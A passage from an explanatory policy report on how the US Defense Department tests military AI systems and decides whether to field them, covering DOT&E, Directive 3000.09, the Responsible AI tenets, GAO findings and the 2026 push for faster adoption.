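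AISI published its counts, so anyone can calculate the intervals in the table above and see how weak the evidence for a doubling is. If a classified test also rested on ten runs, only officials with access could notice.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), such as Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and MITRE's security centre, assess the models independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on developers for funding.

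The proposal would put a second group of experts inside the secret process, which is probably the best available substitute for publication. It would also give more work to centres that already receive more requests than they can handle under their staffing limit. The centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which sponsors them.

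## From test results to decisions on use in the Pentagon

The Pentagon already separates assessment from decision for its own systems, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes for frontier models. If APL or Lincoln Laboratory finds that a detector misses vehicles in fog, it tells the office that paid for the test but has no further authority. Other people can keep the detector out of service, and the effect of a bad result depends largely on which of them learn of it.

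### Who can stop a system

The programme manager, who runs the purchase, usually sees the result first. The manager can order repairs, pay for more tests or restrict the detector to clear weather, but can also decide that users will tolerate the fault. A more senior acquisition official approves each move to the next stage. Both have a schedule to keep, so neither is impartial about a result that would delay it.

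Each armed service also has an agency that runs operational tests, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. These agencies report to the leaders of their service, not to programme managers. But the leaders may want the system badly, and they can often go ahead with it despite an unfavourable report.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is outside the military services and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In a letter quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that Congress created the office in 1983 because M-16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests.

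By law, the Director must approve the plan for a major programme's operational tests before they begin. The programme may build only small first batches until the tests are over and the Director has reported whether they were adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. The Director can therefore delay a system but can't forbid it, because even an unfavourable report meets the legal requirement. The department's leaders then decide what to do. In 1985, after further tests, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, on which the government had already spent about $1.8 billion.

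| Who | What they do with a result | Can they stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Reports it to the sponsor | No |
| Programme manager | Orders repairs, more tests or limits on use | Can hold it back, but superiors may overrule |
| Service test agency | Reports to the service's leaders | No |
| DOT&E | Reports to the Secretary and Congress | Can delay full production of a major system |
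| Senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Approve or refuse certain autonomous weapons | Yes, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review |

The law also bars a contractor that helped develop a major system from helping to set the criteria for judging it in operational tests. Laboratory contracts mostly leave this conflict of interest to the sponsor.

These legal powers apply only to major programmes, which limits how much AI they cover. Nearly all the Air Force AI projects that the Pentagon counted in 2021 were research and development. The law is also built around a single point at which a programme moves from small batches to mass production. But a new version of a detector can be sent to every unit overnight, with no production step, months after the Director's report. Whether it must be tested again then depends mainly on the department's own policy and the programme manager.

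### The review of autonomous weapons

The strictest of those policies is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Under the 2023 text, three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon must pass a second review before it enters service, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

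In the second review, the officials must confirm, among other things, that the weapon has proved reliable and effective in realistic tests, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it. They should refuse approval if the evidence is missing or bad, so a laboratory's result can strongly affect the decision. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review, but not the separate legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

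Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. A drone that searches a road and attacks any tank it recognises would need the review, but one that shows the tank to an operator and waits for permission would not, even if both had the same detector, with the same poor accuracy in fog.

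The exemption is sensible if the operator properly checks each target. Software that only suggests targets does not count as an autonomous weapon either, however many it suggests. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If a proper check took 15 minutes, checking them all that day would take 250 hours of work, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. With fewer people or less time, the operators would start to accept the software's suggestions without checking them properly, and its error rate would matter almost as much as that of an autonomous weapon.

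The directive says commanders must keep "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that such judgement requires a robust understanding of a system's limits, which comes from rigorous testing and training. On that view, operators also need to know a laboratory's results, such as the 68% in fog, before deciding whether to believe an alert.

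The directive is policy, not law, so the Secretary can change it, although Congress requires the department to report any change within 30 days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 directed the CDAO to make sure existing AI policy guidance matched his instructions, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The 2023 wording may therefore change.

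### The responsible-AI tenets

For AI outside the directive, the Pentagon relies on a looser policy called Responsible AI. The GAO, the federal audit agency, traces the policy's history in its report of 14 October, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department adopted a set of ethical principles in February 2020, and the Deputy Secretary added six "foundational tenets" in May 2021. The tenets cover governance, users' trust in AI, the management of AI from design to retirement, the validation of requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work. The CDAO writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out.

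None of this gives testers the power to stop a project. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, described the tenets as a memo that the department has signalled people should implement, but "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. A programme manager could continue a project even if a laboratory found that it had ignored all six tenets.

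The Pentagon has few central staff who might object. By February 2026 the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of the ten posts it had been allowed since 2023, and officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the CDAO was restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of work were still incomplete.

A council of the people responsible for the policy across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force was building its own oversight system during this gap, and its officials had trouble getting other parts of the department to share their practices. The council has met since, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets.

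Unclear responsibilities are an old problem at the CDAO. The Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) had earlier recommended that the office publish a plan for working with the rest of the department and determine which existing guidance still applied. The department responded with a newly approved plan and said it was revising the guidance.

### Ten projects

To see how the tenets work in practice, the GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies, two of which do intelligence work. Each answered questions about one selected AI project.

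*В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), the Azerbaijani news agency Report's account of the GAO study, describes several very different projects. The Army plans to equip its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle with sensors that find and track enemy drones. Special Operations Command is building a system that lets air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together, and the Space Force wants to tell disguised weapons from ordinary debris in orbit. Cyber Command is developing AI agents for cyber operations with Johns Hopkins University, which also runs APL.

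Six of the ten respondents said that their offices had identified risks in operational use. This may be one of the better findings, because any system that is useful in combat has risks, and a team that has identified some has at least looked for them. The other four projects may be safer or at an earlier stage, or nobody may have looked hard enough for their risks.

Four respondents reported a problem with requirements, which is more worrying. KJZZ, in a report from NPR, describes the requirements for these projects as not aligned with the tenets, while EconoTimes reports that none of the requirements matched them. The second version is more specific and suggests that the requirements omitted the tenets rather than contradicted them. Either problem affects testing, because a detector that can't report its own uncertainty will pass if nobody has asked for that ability.

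Seven of the ten respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system after it entered service, and three did not know. Czyz noted that some projects were still in their early stages, so some of those three teams may not have decided yet. But monitoring is hard to add late. If a drone does not store its images, no one can later check how it performed in fog, so the team has to decide whether to store them when it designs the drone.

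The Marine Corps and the Air Force described more obstacles in written answers. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models.

### What ten answers can show

The GAO calls the survey nongeneralizable, meaning that nobody should apply its results to the whole department. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. The ten in the survey were not a random sample of these. The Army and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency each supplied one, although the Army presumably has far more projects. Even with a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%.

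The answers are also self-reported. A respondent who says a system will have continuous monitoring may mean a dedicated team with a drift monitor, or just a phone number for complaints.

Although the survey was small, it found at least four projects that did not write the tenets into their requirements, so the department cannot claim that all its projects do. That was enough to support the GAO's two modest recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had carried out neither by 22 October. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that the GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations, on who does what in AI and who plans its AI workforce.

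An earlier GAO study, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), found a related gap in contracting. It examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including the Department of Defense. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, such as which testing requirements or data rights a contract should include. So if one project team discovers halfway through that its contract gives testers no access to the training data, the next team may well sign the same kind of contract.

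### Fewer testers and secret reports

While the GAO was doing its work, Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, the one test office whose independence Congress had written into law. In May 2025 he told it to shrink from about 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and a senior executive) and to give up its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

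The office kept the same legal duties after it shrank. If the number of programmes stayed the same, each person would have about twice as many to cover. In practice the increase in work would be larger, because contractors had done some of it. A small office can still approve every test plan, but it has less time to notice that all the test flights are over the same desert, or that the supplier has replaced the model since the last report. This makes the legal requirements easier to meet with inadequate testing.

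The reports have also become harder to see. In their letter of 12 August 2026, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to justify the cuts and his classification of weapons reports that had been unclassified. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a report that explains what defeats a sensor is useful to an enemy. But members of Congress who have read a classified report cannot discuss it in public, and a laboratory outside the programme may never learn that a similar sensor failed in rain. Classification also makes it harder to check, years later, whether a laboratory's predictions came true.

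### "AI-first"

Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" fighting force. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The memo also required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release.

The law requires the Director's report on a major programme, so the board cannot waive it. But the board could waive much of the testing that smaller AI projects depend on, because most of that testing is required only by policy. The strategy therefore has its greatest effect on the systems where testers already had the least power.

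The memo also changed what Responsible AI means. According to the GAO, it specified a policy of using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and made a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it. These conditions concern what a model will do. The older conditions on reliability still apply, but a division of three people has to split its attention between the two sets.

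Thirty days is a short time to evaluate a frontier model. In May the department raised the number of suppliers cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight. If each released a new model every three months, testers would have to evaluate 32 models a year, or about one every 11 days. MYSTIC DEPOT, the planned evaluation harness, could make that pace more realistic by running standard tests automatically, but people would still have to find out how a new model fails at a particular military task. A presidential memorandum of 5 June kept the one-month deadline and made assurance one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum named no office to do the assurance work and provided no money for it.

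### The CDAO becomes the Super Intelligence Office

The CDAO has changed its name and its place in the Pentagon. It reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when a memo had it report instead to the under secretary for research and engineering to "drive AI adoption", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The same under secretary oversees the FFRDCs and, under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, approves the development of autonomous weapons. This arrangement may help good testing methods spread, but it also makes one official responsible for rapid adoption and for many of the experts who might argue against it.

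On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), after the same presidential order that led NIST to rename CAISI. The department said existing programmes, requests to industry and partnerships would continue.

However, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the new website no longer described the office's priorities or structure and listed only its two most senior officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. A laboratory that finds a dangerous fault in Maven needs to know who decides what to do about it, and so does an officer who uses the system.

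Vincent does not report that the office withdrew its testing guidance, and the renaming may not have affected it. The JATIC tools are safer from removal than the guidance because their developers publish the code in public software libraries, where a redesign of the office's website cannot remove it.

### The case for speed

Hegseth made the department's case in a speech at SpaceX in January. He complained of committee cycles "measured in months and years", and argued that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The memo on DOT&E adds that some oversight was redundant. Both points have some merit. A crew could die this spring for lack of a sensor that arrives next year, and the services already have their own test agencies.

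A worked example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose an army loses ten vehicles a month to drones. A new AI sensor would halve the losses if it works, so three months of testing would cost 15 vehicles. But if the sensor has a serious hidden fault, crews will rely on it and stop watching the sky, and losses will rise by five a month until someone notices. Let q be the probability of such a fault, m the number of months before anyone notices it in service, and suppose that the test would certainly find it. Fielding the sensor at once is better if

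15(1 − q) > 5mq, which means q < 3 / (3 + m).

If crews would notice a fault within three months, the army should run the test only if the chance of a fault is above 50%. If the fault would stay hidden for a year, the threshold falls to 20%. The case for skipping the test to save time is therefore much stronger if the department monitors its systems closely in service, but three of the ten officials could not confirm that it does.

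The department does not appear to have published any measurement of how long DOT&E or the responsible-AI rules delayed AI systems, or of what the delays cost. It missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even though the Barrier Removal Board had existed for half a year by then. This suggests that testing rules were not the only obstacle, but the evidence is weak because the projects may have been harder than expected.

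### The case against

The critics fear that nobody independent will be left to find a defect before an enemy does. Their best evidence is the M-16, the standard example of a weapon whose users discovered its faults in combat. It malfunctioned in Vietnam, and Congress responded by creating the office that has now lost half its staff.

The evidence for AI is thinner. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The range shows that reliability depends strongly on the model and the task, but the benchmark dates from the spring of 2025, and answering obscure factual questions is not much like choosing a target. Kane and Chaudhry give no example of an AI system that failed in combat because someone had skipped a test. Outsiders cannot tell whether there are no such cases or whether they appear in reports that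 are now classified.

They call the removal of many barriers long overdue and do not want the old system back, but they object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. They also think skipping evaluation may defeat its own purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it.

MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a GAO study of ordinary weapons testing, which compared the Pentagon's test policies with the methods of companies that bring complicated products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users what they think. The Pentagon's policies for the programmes that account for most of its weapons spending largely leave these practices out. A tester who joins a detector project in its first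 month can point out that nobody has collected images of fog, and a few more flights will fix the problem. If the tester arrives two years later, the project must either accept a delay or use a detector that doesn't work in fog.

The GAO's claim that better testing would speed up purchases is plausible but unproven, because the study compares practices and does not measure how much time the Pentagon would save. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which was that the Navy formally require continuous input from users in its test plans. The Navy replied that its existing policy is for programmes to work with the fleet.
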